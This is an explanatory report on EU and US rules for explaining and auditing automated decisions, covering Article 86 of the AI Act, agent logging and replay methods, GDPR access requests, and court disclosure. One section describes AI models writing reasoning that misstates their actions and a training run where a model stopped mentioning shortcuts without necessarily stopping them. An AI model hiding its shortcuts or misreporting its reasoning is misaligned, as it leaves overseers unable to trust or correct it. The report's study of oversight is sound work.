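The European Union postponed these duties days before they were due to start. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. For Annex III systems, it delayed the application of the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include the logging duties, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The reason given in the preamble was delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

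It did not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. According to *Article 86*, a page of the European Commission's AI Act help service, the article entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an Annex III system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision significantly affects a person and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must provide the explanation. Mahale therefore identifies a gap of about sixteen months in which people have a right to an explanation but the AI Act doesn't require anyone to have kept the records it would be based on.

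Two related duties also moved to December 2027. Until then, the AI Act does not require deployers to tell people that an Annex III system is involved in a decision about them, and authorities can't use Article 21 to demand the logs. Someone refused a loan has to find out about the system some other way before she can ask for an explanation of it.

How much the gap matters depends on what counts as an explanation. "The system scored you 41, we refuse anyone below 45, and a clerk approved the result" covers the system's role and arguably the main elements of the decision. Mahale notes that Article 86 does not extend to how the system produced its output. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, goes further and insists that the information must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. For Mara, that information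 would have to include the eviction, and the agency can mention it only if somebody stored it.

Mahale slightly overstates the problem by writing that nobody is currently required to keep such a record. The AI Act's logging rules are not in force, but data-protection law can require records, as *Rijkeboer* showed, and banks have their own record-keeping rules.

### Does Article 86 apply yet?

Lawyers' published summaries support the August 2026 date in general terms. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions apply from 2 August 2026 unless the regulation postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) adds that the postponement covers only Chapter III and leaves other obligations for high-risk systems in place. But the White & Case summary does not mention Article 86. A reluctant deployer could also draw two arguments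 from the legal text that these summaries don't address.

Article 86 covers decisions based on "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III". Article 6, which makes the listed systems high-risk and contains exceptions for those that pose no significant risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III. A deployer could therefore argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027. An opponent could reply that Article 86 identifies the systems by their listing in the annex, and that legislators could have added Article 86 to the list of postponed provisions if they had wanted to delay it.

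The other argument, about systems already in use, is harder to answer. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to "operators" of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new start date only if the design changes significantly on or after that date. Operators, as the Act defines them, include deployers. Taken literally, this exempts a bank that uses a credit-scoring system bought in 2025, or one bought next month. No private deployer would then owe anyone an explanation under Article 86 before December 2027.

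Legislators probably didn't mean to leave a right in force with nothing for it to apply to. The regulation's preamble describes the exemption as a grace period that lets companies keep selling and using unchanged products without new obligations or certification, which suggests that legislators were thinking mainly of product rules. But the wording favours the deployer. Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but it is still unclear whether any particular deployer has to comply with it today.

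The regulation added one power that could preserve evidence in the meantime. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, may order operators within its remit to retain the data and documents it needs to assess compliance. Its remit mainly covers companies that developed both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Such an order stops a company from deleting logs but doesn't help if the company never made any.

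### When a decision has many steps

An AI agent complicates record-keeping because a mistake may happen at any of many steps. Suppose the letting agency replaces its scoring software with an agent that reads an application, searches court records, queries a credit bureau, emails the previous landlord and writes a recommendation. The agent might attribute the wrong eviction to Mara when it searches for her name, when it decides that two people are the same, or when it summarises the results. An investigator could not tell which step went wrong from a log of only the application and the recommendation.

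*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024), an early proposal for tracking what agents do, suggested three measures. *Agent identifiers* tell the other party that it is dealing with an agent, and which one. *Real-time monitoring* flags problematic behaviour as it happens. *Activity logs* keep an agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation. If the credit bureau received an identifier with the agency's query, for example, it could match its own records to the agent's log. The proposal is harder to apply to agents that people run on their own computers, where no intermediary company keeps the log. Chan and colleagues also warned that these measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

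Since then, researchers and standards bodies have specified more than they have adopted. In June 2025 the Commission renewed its request for European standards to support the AI Act, including one on logging. According to Mahale, the request specifies only that the logging standard should cover all the elements of Article 12 of the Act, even though the Act leaves the details to the standard. The European standards bodies put a draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, out for comment until 20 August 2026, but did not make the text public. Mahale found no AI Act standard that the EU had yet officially recognised.

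Research on agents is in a similar state. According to Mahale, *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues, rates the measures for tracing what agents did as only proposed, with no agreed definitions or adopted tests. The 2026 regulation mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the organisations that certify AI systems, and that list does not affect what an agent's log should contain.

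### How an idle step can look decisive

Even a complete list of an agent's steps may not reveal which of them caused the result. Mahale shows this with a simulated agent that takes four steps, each ending in 0 or 1.

1. An idle step produces 0 or 1 at random, and nothing uses the result.
2. A retrieval step also produces 0 or 1 at random. In a case like Mara's, 1 could mean "eviction found".
3. Another idle step produces a random result that nothing uses.
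4. The final step copies the retrieval result with probability 0.9 and reverses it with probability 0.1.

Half of the outcome comes directly from the retrieval step and half from the final step:

outcome = ½ × retrieval + ½ × final step

In the run under investigation, the retrieval and final steps both produced 1, so the outcome was 1. To measure a step's influence, an investigator reruns that step many times, runs the later steps on each new result, and compares the average outcome with the original 1.

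The simplest method reruns every later step with new randomness. If the investigator redoes the retrieval, it comes out as 0 or 1 equally often, so the average outcome is 0.5 and the retrieval's influence is −0.5. Redoing the opening idle step also reruns the retrieval, so the average is again 0.5 and the idle step gets the same −0.5. Redoing either the second idle step or the final step leaves the retrieval at 1 and reruns the final step, which may reverse it, so the average is ½ + ½ × 0.9 = 0.95 and both steps get −0.05. Mahale proves that these ties occur on every run of this agent, so no cutoff could separate the idle steps from the others.

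A better method reuses the random numbers from the original run. When the investigator redoes an idle step, the retrieval and final steps then come out the same as before, so the idle step correctly gets 0. The retrieval step still gets −0.5.

This method fails on about one run in ten, when the final step reverses the retrieval result. Suppose the retrieval produced 1 and the final step turned it into 0, giving an outcome of 0.5. If the investigator changes the retrieval to 0 and reuses the same randomness, the final step reverses that too and produces 1. The outcome is still 0.5, so the retrieval scores 0 even though it directly supplied half of the outcome. The table shows both kinds of run, and its last column follows from Mahale's definitions.

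| Step | New randomness, normal run | Original randomness, normal run | Original randomness, reversed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First idle step | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Second idle step | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Final step | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.45 |

To find the hidden influence, the investigator can hold the final step at its recorded value of 0 and rerun only the retrieval. In half of the reruns, the retrieval changes from 1 to 0 and the outcome falls from 0.5 to 0, so the average effect is −0.25. A weakness of this check is that it can combine a retrieval result with a final step that would rarely have followed it.

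The zero is exact only because the two halves of the outcome have equal weight. Mahale tried five other weightings and never got an exact zero, but the method can still mislead in those cases. If the retrieval's direct share were 0.4 instead of 0.5, its score in the reversed run would be +0.1, the opposite sign from its direct effect of −0.2.

Reasonable investigators can also disagree about which step to blame. Mahale compared the method that reuses randomness with a rule from Jaineet Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which picks the latest step that still has a detectable effect. In 60 simulated runs, Shah's rule always picked the final step, while Mahale's method scored the retrieval highest in 52. Shah's rule finds when the outcome became settled, and Mahale's method finds the step whose own result made the most difference. If one company supplied the court search and another supplied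 the tool that acted on it, each could use a respectable method to blame the other.

### What a later replay needs

To run these tests on a real decision, an investigator needs much more than a transcript. Mahale lists twelve requirements. The basic ones cover the order and type of the steps, each step's input and output, and the rule that turned the last output into a decision. Mahale believes most monitoring tools already capture roughly this much.

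The harder requirements let an investigator rerun a step under the original conditions. The provider must record the source of each random choice, so that she can reproduce it after changing an earlier step. She also needs the exact model, software and type of chip, and a copy of any outside data that the agent saw, since the court's website may have changed. The provider should label each tool as safe or unsafe to run again, because searching court records twice does no harm but sending a second refusal letter might.

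Mahale calls the record of random choices the most important requirement to adopt early, because including it in the original design creates no burden and nobody can add it afterwards. The most burdensome requirement is a record of how likely the model was to choose each possible next token. The estimates are still possible without that record, but they are less precise.

Mahale's paper includes a detailed plan for checking whether the logs that companies already keep identify the steps that mattered, but Mahale had no live regulated system to run it on. The mathematics shows that the two methods can fail, but not how often they would fail on a lender's agent.

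Many people wronged by an agent would never need a replay. If the log shows a court search for Mara's name and a result with another woman's date of birth, anyone can see the mistake. Replay becomes useful when several steps might be responsible and a court has to divide the blame. That is a reason to require a record of every step's inputs and outputs for all consequential decisions, along with the random choices, which take almost no storage, but to keep the full token probabilities only where the stakes justify it.

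### Why a model's own account is not a log

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but nothing guarantees that this text is an accurate record of how they reached a decision, because they generate it in the same way as the rest of their output. An agent might write that it compared the dates of birth when it never opened the court file. A log made by the surrounding software would contain no request for that file.

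Training can widen the difference between a model's written reasoning and what it does. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model then discussed its shortcuts openly much less often, but did not necessarily take fewer of them. If a company penalised an AI letting agent for writing about irrelevant personal details, the agent might stop mentioning them but still refuse the same applicants.

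Written reasoning is still worth saving as one of the model's outputs. If the text mentions an eviction, Mara's lawyer knows to look for one, but the lawyer has to check the log even if the text doesn't mention any.

### The cost of storage and the danger of keeping everything

The cost of storage is a weak objection to keeping records for ordinary scoring systems. If each decision needs 10 kilobytes, a million decisions would take up 10 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. An agent that takes 50 steps per task and records 20 kilobytes for each would need a megabyte per task, or a terabyte for a million tasks, about as much as a laptop can hold.

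Token probabilities take far more storage. For a model with 100,000 possible tokens, recording each probability in two bytes would take 200 kilobytes for every token the model writes. At 5,000 tokens per task, that is a gigabyte per task and 1,000 terabytes for a million tasks. These figures are invented, but they show why a provider might agree to keep detailed logs and still refuse this part of Mahale's list.

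Keeping old systems in working order may cost more than keeping their logs. Mahale notes that a replay is valid only with the original combination of software and chips. A provider that promised replays for ten years would have to maintain ten-year-old equipment, and few decisions are important enough to justify that. The logged inputs and outputs can still be read without the old equipment.

Privacy is the more serious objection. A full log of the letting agent's work would contain the bank statements and family circumstances of every applicant, including the many who got the flat and never complained. Someone could steal it, and the agency could use it for marketing. A court could also order the company to preserve records that people expected it to delete, as happened with ChatGPT conversations. Mahale would keep agents' logs for as long as the technical documentation, which could mean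 ten years. Keeping every applicant's bank statements that long would be very hard to defend, and Mahale leaves open how the retention period fits with data-protection law.

A provider can reduce the risk by keeping sensitive documents in restricted storage and logging a *hash* of each one instead, a short code calculated from the document's contents that changes if anyone alters them. If the agency later produced Mara's application, an expert could recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody had edited it. But a hash cannot recreate a document that the agency has deleted, and someone could work out a simple entry such as "eviction: yes" by hashing both possible answers.

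If retention periods were tied to the time limits for claims, companies could still delete records routinely. But once someone complains, the company should have to keep her record until the case ends. It could still delete other applicants' files on schedule, except for a sample of approvals and refusals that an auditor would need to check whether the system treats similar people alike.

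## What do people get when they ask an organisation for their own data?

If Mara lives in the EU, she can ask for her part of the record under Article 15 of the GDPR. Anyone can make this request to an organisation that handles their personal data, and can authorise a lawyer or a union to make it for them. Mara doesn't need a special form or a reason. She writes to the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The letting agency is certainly a controller, and the software company may be one too.

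The agency must answer within one month. It can take two more if her request is complicated, but it has to tell her about the delay within the first month. The first copy is free, and the agency may ask for proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts about who she is.

| What the agency must provide | What Mara could learn from it |
|---|---|
| A copy of her data | Her score of 41, and the eviction |
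| The purposes of using the data | That the agency scores applicants |
| The recipients | Which companies saw her application |
| Any available information on the source of data she didn't supply | Which data broker reported the eviction |
| How long it will keep the data, or how it will decide | How soon the record could disappear |
| Whether it makes automated decisions, and "meaningful information about the logic involved" | How the eviction affected her score |

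In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice ruled that people can generally demand the names of the actual recipients of their data. A phrase like "our business partners" is not enough if the organisation knows who they are.

The entry on sources may help Mara most. Once somebody names the broker that matched her name to the eviction, she can send it a request too, even if the AI Act's logging duties don't cover it. If the agency refers her to the software company, which refers her to the broker, three answers at one month each take three months, or nine if everyone uses the extension. The AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months, so some logs could be deleted before she gets the last answer.

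Article 15 covers only her own data. She would not receive other applicants' scores, so she couldn't tell whether the agency had accepted people with files like hers.

### Did the clerk decide, or the score?

The duty to explain the logic applies at least to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Article 22 of the GDPR allows such decisions only in limited circumstances, for example when a contract requires them or the person consents. In those two cases, the person can give their point of view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

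Companies can try to avoid this by splitting the work between them. The letting agency could say that its clerk made the decision, and the software company could say that it only supplied a number. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, made the second argument when someone who had been refused a loan asked how it had calculated a score. The Court of Justice rejected that argument in 2023. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the ruling, an automated credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract.

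Without this ruling, the applicant would have had nobody to ask, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA, which did, would not have counted as making the decision. Mara's agency refused everyone below 45 and its clerk spent four seconds on her file, so it plainly drew strongly on the score, and she could demand an explanation directly from the software company. An agency that used the score as a minor factor would have a better argument for refusing an explanation, but it would still have to give her the score.

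### The €10 phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what such an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. A phone operator refused to sign or extend the contract with a woman, called CK in the judgment, because an automated credit assessment had found that she couldn't afford it.

The credit company, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, sent her a score and told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that later heard her case, this information showed that she had very good credit. The assessment behind the refusal had reached the opposite conclusion.

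Austria's data-protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to say more, and lost in October 2019. That judgment became final, but the company still sent CK nothing new. The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the judgment but declined because it thought the company had already said enough, so CK had to sue again.

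The Vienna court asked an expert what the company would have to hand over. The expert listed the personal data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

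The Court of Justice held that a person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she can understand. The company can't satisfy this by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, and it can't refuse because the system is complicated. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. Mara, for example, might be told that she would have scored 78 without the eviction. If Dun & Bradstreet had calculated one result for CK and another for the phone operator, it also had to explain the difference.

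Mara could use the copy of her data to show that the eviction wasn't hers, but she would have to trust the company's claim that it had lowered her score by 37 points. The Vienna court had warned that the right would be useless if a company could give false information. The Court of Justice answered that people can check their data through the ordinary right to a copy, and it did not adopt the expert's list of comparison scores.

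The Court was stricter about trade secrets. It held that the GDPR does not permit a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret. A company that believes an answer would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in that case and can order full or partial disclosure. Secrecy can limit the answer, but it should not be a reason to withhold everything.

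Suppose the software company tells a judge that its weights are secret. The judge could review the whole formula and order the company to tell Mara how much the eviction counted and that it had matched records by name alone. The other weights would stay confidential. Mara would get the facts she needs to contest her score, and a competitor could not use those facts to rebuild the model.

The procedure also makes it riskier for an organisation to claim secrecy without good reason, because someone independent may examine the claim. But the person has to complain first, and few would persist as long as CK, who was still in court more than five years after winning a final judgment in a dispute over a €120-a-year contract.

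### How often do organisations answer?

Many requests fail before any dispute over trade secrets arises. For *How do app vendors respond to subject access requests?* (2020), Jacob Leon Kröger, Jens Lindemann and Dominik Herrmann sent requests to the vendors of 225 mobile apps popular in Germany three times between 2015 and 2019, without revealing that they were researchers. Depending on the round, 19% to 26% of the vendors could not be reached or never replied, and 15% to 53% fulfilled the request. Some of the other replies were deceptive or misleading.

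The GDPR took effect in May 2018, during the study, and allowed much larger fines than the old law. Yet vendors fulfilled fewer requests at the end of the study than they had around that date. The study covered app vendors, which may handle requests better now, so its percentages can't be assumed to hold for lenders or employers today. The results show that a right can exist for years while a large share of the people who use it get an incomplete answer or none.

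For *Collectively exercising the right of access* (2018), by René Mahieu, Hadi Asghari and Michel van Eeten, volunteers in the Netherlands sent more than a hundred requests for their own data and shared the replies. Many organisations broke the rules, and the volunteers generally didn't feel that they understood what happened to their data. Comparing the replies made them more useful. A person with one vague letter can't tell whether the organisation has more information unless she can compare it with, for example, the ten pages a similar organisation sent her neighbour.

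Answering too readily is also dangerous. James Pavur and Casey Knerr tested this in 2019 by having Pavur request Knerr's data, with her consent, from about 150 organisations. Roughly a quarter of the 83 that held data about her sent it to him without properly checking who he was. Identity checks therefore protect people's data even if they cause some delay, though an organisation can also use repeated checks to make people give up.

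### What Uber and Ola drivers found out

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola got much further by going to court. British and Portuguese drivers sued the companies in Amsterdam, where both had European subsidiaries, with support from the App Drivers and Couriers Union and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data. In 2021 a district court rejected much of what the drivers asked for, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely reversed those decisions.

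Some of the drivers had lost their accounts after Uber's systems flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that this human involvement was little more than symbolic, so the decisions counted as automated and Uber had to explain them. The court also ordered the companies to explain how their systems allocated rides and set prices. Ola's disclosures had to include the fraud scores and earnings profiles it kept on drivers.

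Uber and Ola also argued that the drivers were abusing the right of access because they wanted to pool their data and bargain with it. The court rejected that argument, and it did not accept that trade secrecy entitled the companies to withhold an explanation from a driver who had lost his work.

Uber still didn't give two of the drivers an adequate explanation, and in October 2023 a Dutch court ordered it to pay €584,000 in accumulated penalties. The Dutch data-protection authority fined the company €10 million in January 2024 after complaints from more than 170 French drivers. Among other failings, Uber had made its access-request form hard to find in the drivers' app.

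A driver who learns what Uber accused him of can answer the accusation, ask for his account back and claim lost earnings. When drivers pool their data, researchers can also measure how Uber divides fares across many trips. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford analysed about 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers who had used access requests to get their records. After Uber introduced "dynamic pricing", under which an algorithm varies both the passenger's fare and the driver's pay, its median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips it kept more than half.

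A driver could have suspected this from his own earnings but couldn't have shown that it was happening across the workforce. In November 2025 Worker Info Exchange used the findings in a legal demand that Uber stop setting pay this way and compensate drivers, and it threatened a collective lawsuit in Amsterdam. The drivers had done something close to an audit with a right meant for individuals, but they still didn't learn how the algorithm set the price of any particular trip.

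### New rights for platform workers

The drivers spent years in court to get explanations that the EU's Platform Work Directive (2024) now requires platforms to offer. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Its rules on automated systems also cover self-employed people, which matters because many platforms insist that their drivers and couriers are not employees.

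A platform must describe its automated monitoring and decision systems to workers by their first working day, including the main factors those systems use and the reasons it might suspend an account or refuse payment. It must give more detailed information to workers' representatives and, on request, to authorities. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account, and the worker must receive written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If she asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of the decision or, where that is impossible, offer compensation.

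This is much better for a suspended courier than Article 15 on its own. She doesn't have to guess that an algorithm was involved or wait a month for a file, and the same procedure gives her both the reasons and a review. But a directive works mainly through national legislation, so in a country that missed the deadline, a courier generally can't rely on it in a case against a private company.

### What Americans found in their credit files

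The United States has let people inspect the data behind a score for much longer. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gave Americans a right to learn what is in their credit files, and it also covers the reports that landlords buy on prospective tenants. If Mara lived in the United States, a landlord who rejected her because of such a report would have to tell her so and name the company that supplied it. She could then get a free copy and dispute any mistake, which the company would generally have 30 days to investigate.

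The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection agency, studied how many people find mistakes when they check their credit files. In the study, which it reported to Congress in December 2012, 1,001 people reviewed their files from the three national credit bureaus with help from trained staff. They disputed anything that looked wrong and might affect their credit.

| Result | People, out of 1,001 |
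|---|---|
| Found and disputed a possible error | 262 |
| Got at least one file changed | 206 |
| Saw their credit score change | 129 |
| Moved into a better risk category | 52 |

About one person in four found something to dispute, and nearly four out of five of those got a change. For about one in twenty of all participants, the correction was large enough that a lender might have offered a lower interest rate. Among the roughly 200 million Americans with files, that would be about 10 million people.

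These people could all have asked for their files without the study, but it gave them a reason to look and someone to help them read the file. Stewart puts ordinary disputes at about 4% of credit users a year. That figure isn't directly comparable with the study's, which could include errors that had been in files for many years, but the gap suggests that many mistakes go uncorrected because nobody checks.

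The figures may also be too low, because an error counted as confirmed only if a bureau changed the file. In 2015 the Commission went back to 121 participants with unresolved disputes. Nearly 70% still believed that at least some of the information was wrong, though neither their opinion nor the bureaus' shows who was right.

American credit files are a favourable case for access because they look much alike, there is a standard way to dispute them, and a typical mistake is a debt that someone has already paid or that belongs to someone else. Mara's eviction is that kind of mistake. A person whom a model assesses badly from correct data would find nothing in such a file to dispute.

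### When is a request an abuse?

Access requests are free in the EU, while the organisation has to find the data, remove other people's details and write an answer. This makes the right easy to use, but it also means people can make requests mainly to put pressure on the organisation. Under Article 12(5) of the GDPR, organisations can refuse "manifestly unfounded or excessive" requests or charge a fee for them, and Europeans now disagree about how broad that exception should be.

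The leading case involves Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in Germany. A man living in Austria signed up for its newsletter and sent it an access request thirteen days later. The business refused, citing reports that he routinely subscribed to newsletters, asked for his data and then claimed compensation. He maintained that his request was legitimate and demanded at least €1,000 for the refusal.

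The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 19 March 2026 that even a person's first request for their own data can be excessive (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24*, press release, 2026). The organisation has to show that the person made the request to create the conditions for a compensation claim artificially, and not to learn about the use of their data and check that it was lawful. Courts should consider whether the person had to provide the data, why they did so, how soon afterwards they made the request, and how they behaved. A public record of many similar requests and claims can count against them. The Court left the German judges to decide whether the man in this case had abused the right.

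The law firm DLA Piper warns companies not to treat the ruling as permission to reject requests that are merely inconvenient. Under the ruling, someone whose request is genuine can also claim compensation for a wrongful refusal, even if the organisation did nothing else unlawful with her data. Her uncertainty about what data it holds can count as harm. But she has to prove that she suffered that harm, and she gets nothing if her own conduct was its main cause.

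It makes sense to distinguish between using an access request to investigate a wrong and using one to create a wrong. Mara was refused the flat before she made her request, and she would still have lost it if she had never asked for her data. The newsletter subscriber complained only that the request was refused.

### The Commission's proposal

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a wider exception to the right of access as part of its Digital Omnibus package. An organisation could treat a request as excessive if the person making it "abuses" their GDPR rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The preamble would also let organisations prove abuse to a lower standard and classify very broad requests as excessive.

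The argument for this is partly about cost. A company that receives 10,000 requests a year would spend half a million euros answering them at €50 each, the top of the range that Stewart cites. An employee's request for all emails that mention them could cost far more, because somebody has to read the emails and black out what they reveal about colleagues. An employee in a pay dispute could send such a request mainly to push the company to settle because that would cost less than answering.

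A trade association of German landlords made a similar complaint, that people misuse access requests to pursue "unrelated claims" such as rent reductions. René Mahieu, who co-wrote the Dutch study of access requests, quotes the complaint in *The Ominous Omnibus* (2025). He argues that the Commission took much of its wording from this group and two other trade associations, one of which represents Meta and Uber, among others.

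The landlords' example is a better argument against the change than for it. A tenant who uses her file to show that she has been overpaying is using information to get a remedy, which is what a gateway right is for. If her request counted as having "purposes other than the protection of their data", people could still use access requests to correct a wrong address, but not to prove discrimination or unpaid wages.

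The proposed wording may not go that far. Mahieu acknowledges that it could mean only that organisations may refuse abusive requests, which is already the law. A legal commentary published by Mondaq likewise argues, in the proposal's favour, that a request would still have to be an abuse and the organisation would still have to show it. But an ambiguous rule favours the organisation, because it applies the exception first and a person who disagrees has to complain or sue.

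Mahieu's main objection is that the right of access has never depended on a person's motive. In a 2023 case, the Court of Justice held that a patient was entitled to a free first copy of his medical records, whatever he wanted it for. Mahieu adds that women in Slovakia sought their files to prove that doctors had sterilised them against their will, and that Uber drivers used access to contest unlawful working conditions. He also thinks a test of motive would be unworkable, because an organisation can't know what a person intends and anyone could write that they want to protect their data.

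This last point weakens his warning a little, since a rule that people can evade with one sentence would stop few of them, mostly those who admit they want to sue. Organisations could also look for evidence of motive elsewhere, such as an open employment dispute.

He is more clearly right about broad requests. Mara can't ask specifically for the eviction record, because she doesn't know it exists. When the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems asked Facebook for all his data, the company called the request excessive and said its download tool already gave him everything relevant. Austria's Supreme Court rejected that argument. If organisations could refuse requests for "everything", they could decide which parts of a file a person gets to know about.

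Trade unions and digital-rights groups share his concerns. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the proposal would weaken the data-protection rights of all workers in the EU. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, expects organisations to use the new grounds to refuse, delay and charge for requests.

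The European Data Protection Board's existing guidance offers a middle position. By Mahieu's account, it lets organisations refuse requests that people use as blackmail or send only to cause disruption. But an organisation that asks someone to narrow her request must still give her everything if she declines. The guidance would have protected the optician from a scheme to extract compensation, without requiring Mara to know what is in her file before she sees it. It does little about honest requests that are very expensive to answer, and those are the best remaining argument for some further limit.

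### What national governments want

The EU's national governments, which negotiate legislation in the Council of the European Union, moved towards that middle position. The Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from 22 June, drops the Commission's phrase about other purposes from the preamble. Under the draft, a request is excessive if the organisation can demonstrate "an abusive intention". Its examples include sending many near-identical requests just to cause harm, offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit, and provoking a violation only to claim compensation for it. Repeated requests are not automatically excessive under the draft, which also removes the instruction that people be as specific as possible.

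One of the draft's new examples of abuse is making a request with the intention to "adversely affect a judicial procedure". This could reasonably apply to someone who floods the other side with requests the week before a hearing, but a company that is losing a lawsuit may think that any request for damaging evidence affects the case adversely. If lawmakers keep this example, they should specify that gathering evidence for a genuine claim is not an abuse. The draft would also apply the same idea of excessiveness to complaints to data-protection authorities, so someone whom a company accuses of abuse could face the same accusation when they complain to the regulator.

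Governments continued negotiating over the summer and agreed their position on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The public argument was mostly about other parts of the package. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) describes the governments' decision to keep the existing definition of personal data, along with new rules on cookies and AI training. Keeping the definition indirectly protects access, because Article 15 covers only personal data.

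The European Parliament has not yet agreed its own position. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a joint draft from two of its committees that largely preserves people's existing rights over their data. Members then proposed many changes. noyb, the privacy organisation founded by Schrems, analysed more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy for its *Ranking*. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business federation, reports in *Digital Omnibus* that disputes inside the European People's Party, the largest group in the Parliament, led to a pause in the talks.

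Rudl expects the Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which it can start negotiating with the Council. Until they agree on a new text, an organisation can refuse Mara's request as abusive only if it meets the test in *Brillen Rottler*. Her wish to sue over the lost flat would not be enough to meet that test.

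## What has come out only through court-ordered disclosure?

If Mara sued in the United States, she could get much more than her own file. Her lawyers could demand other applicants' scores, the software company's test results and its emails about mistaken identities. They could also question under oath the engineer who wrote the name-matching rule. But discovery is normally open only to someone who has already filed a claim, whereas a person can make an access request to find out whether she has one.

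### From complaint to sanctions

An American lawsuit begins with a *complaint*, which sets out what the defendant did and why it was unlawful. The defendant usually responds with a *motion to dismiss*, and the judge decides whether the alleged facts, if true, amount to a legal wrong. Since two Supreme Court rulings in 2007 and 2009, those facts must also make the claim plausible, so merely alleging that "the system is biased" is not enough. Full discovery usually starts only after a complaint has passed this test.

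Each side then sends the other requests for documents, data and written answers, and questions witnesses under oath in *depositions*. The two sides argue over scope, because the evidence has to be relevant and the effort proportionate to what is at stake. These limits protect both sides. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Denied Request to Obtain New York Times' AI Tool Logs* (2025) reports that a judge refused OpenAI's request for the logs of an AI tool the New York Times used, because they were neither relevant nor proportionate.

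If the evidence is confidential, the judge can issue a *protective order* that limits who may read it and what they may use it for. The other side's lawyers and experts may then see documents that the public never sees. A party that disobeys a discovery order risks *sanctions*. The judge can make that party pay costs, bar it from using certain evidence, treat a disputed fact as proven or, in extreme cases, decide the whole lawsuit against it.

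### Needing facts to get facts

Under these rules, a rejected applicant can't make anyone tell her how a system treated her unless she first writes a plausible complaint, and she will struggle to write one without that information.

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, which sells hiring software to employers, shows how little evidence a plaintiff can need for a case to proceed. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports that Mobley sued in 2023, claiming that the company's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. He says it blocked him from more than 100 jobs. From outside, he could see only the rejections. In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint, partly because it contained too few facts about Workday's role, but let him try again. His new complaint described a rejection that arrived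 at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Lin accepted this as a sign that the decision might have been automated, and most of the case went ahead.

Mobley and his lawyers now know much more. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from 10 November 2026 in which Workday discusses the three features at issue. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says two companies built them, using different data, and that each employer chooses whether to switch them on. Of the roughly 600 employers covered by the applicants' declarations, 112 had enabled at least one of the features.

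More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case. To qualify, they must show that one of these features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday argues that there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority, and it has asked Lin to break up the group. If that evidence exists, Workday or the employer has it, so an applicant can't produce it herself.

Workday also points out that the data handed over in discovery contain no ages, so the applicants' expert did not analyse age. If nobody recorded them, discovery can't supply them, but they might be estimated from graduation years, and those estimates would be open to challenge.

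Workday also argues, less convincingly, that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer used the features. If employers without the features rejected 80% of older applicants and employers with them rejected 90%, statements from rejected applicants would look the same in both groups, even though the features had made rejection more likely.

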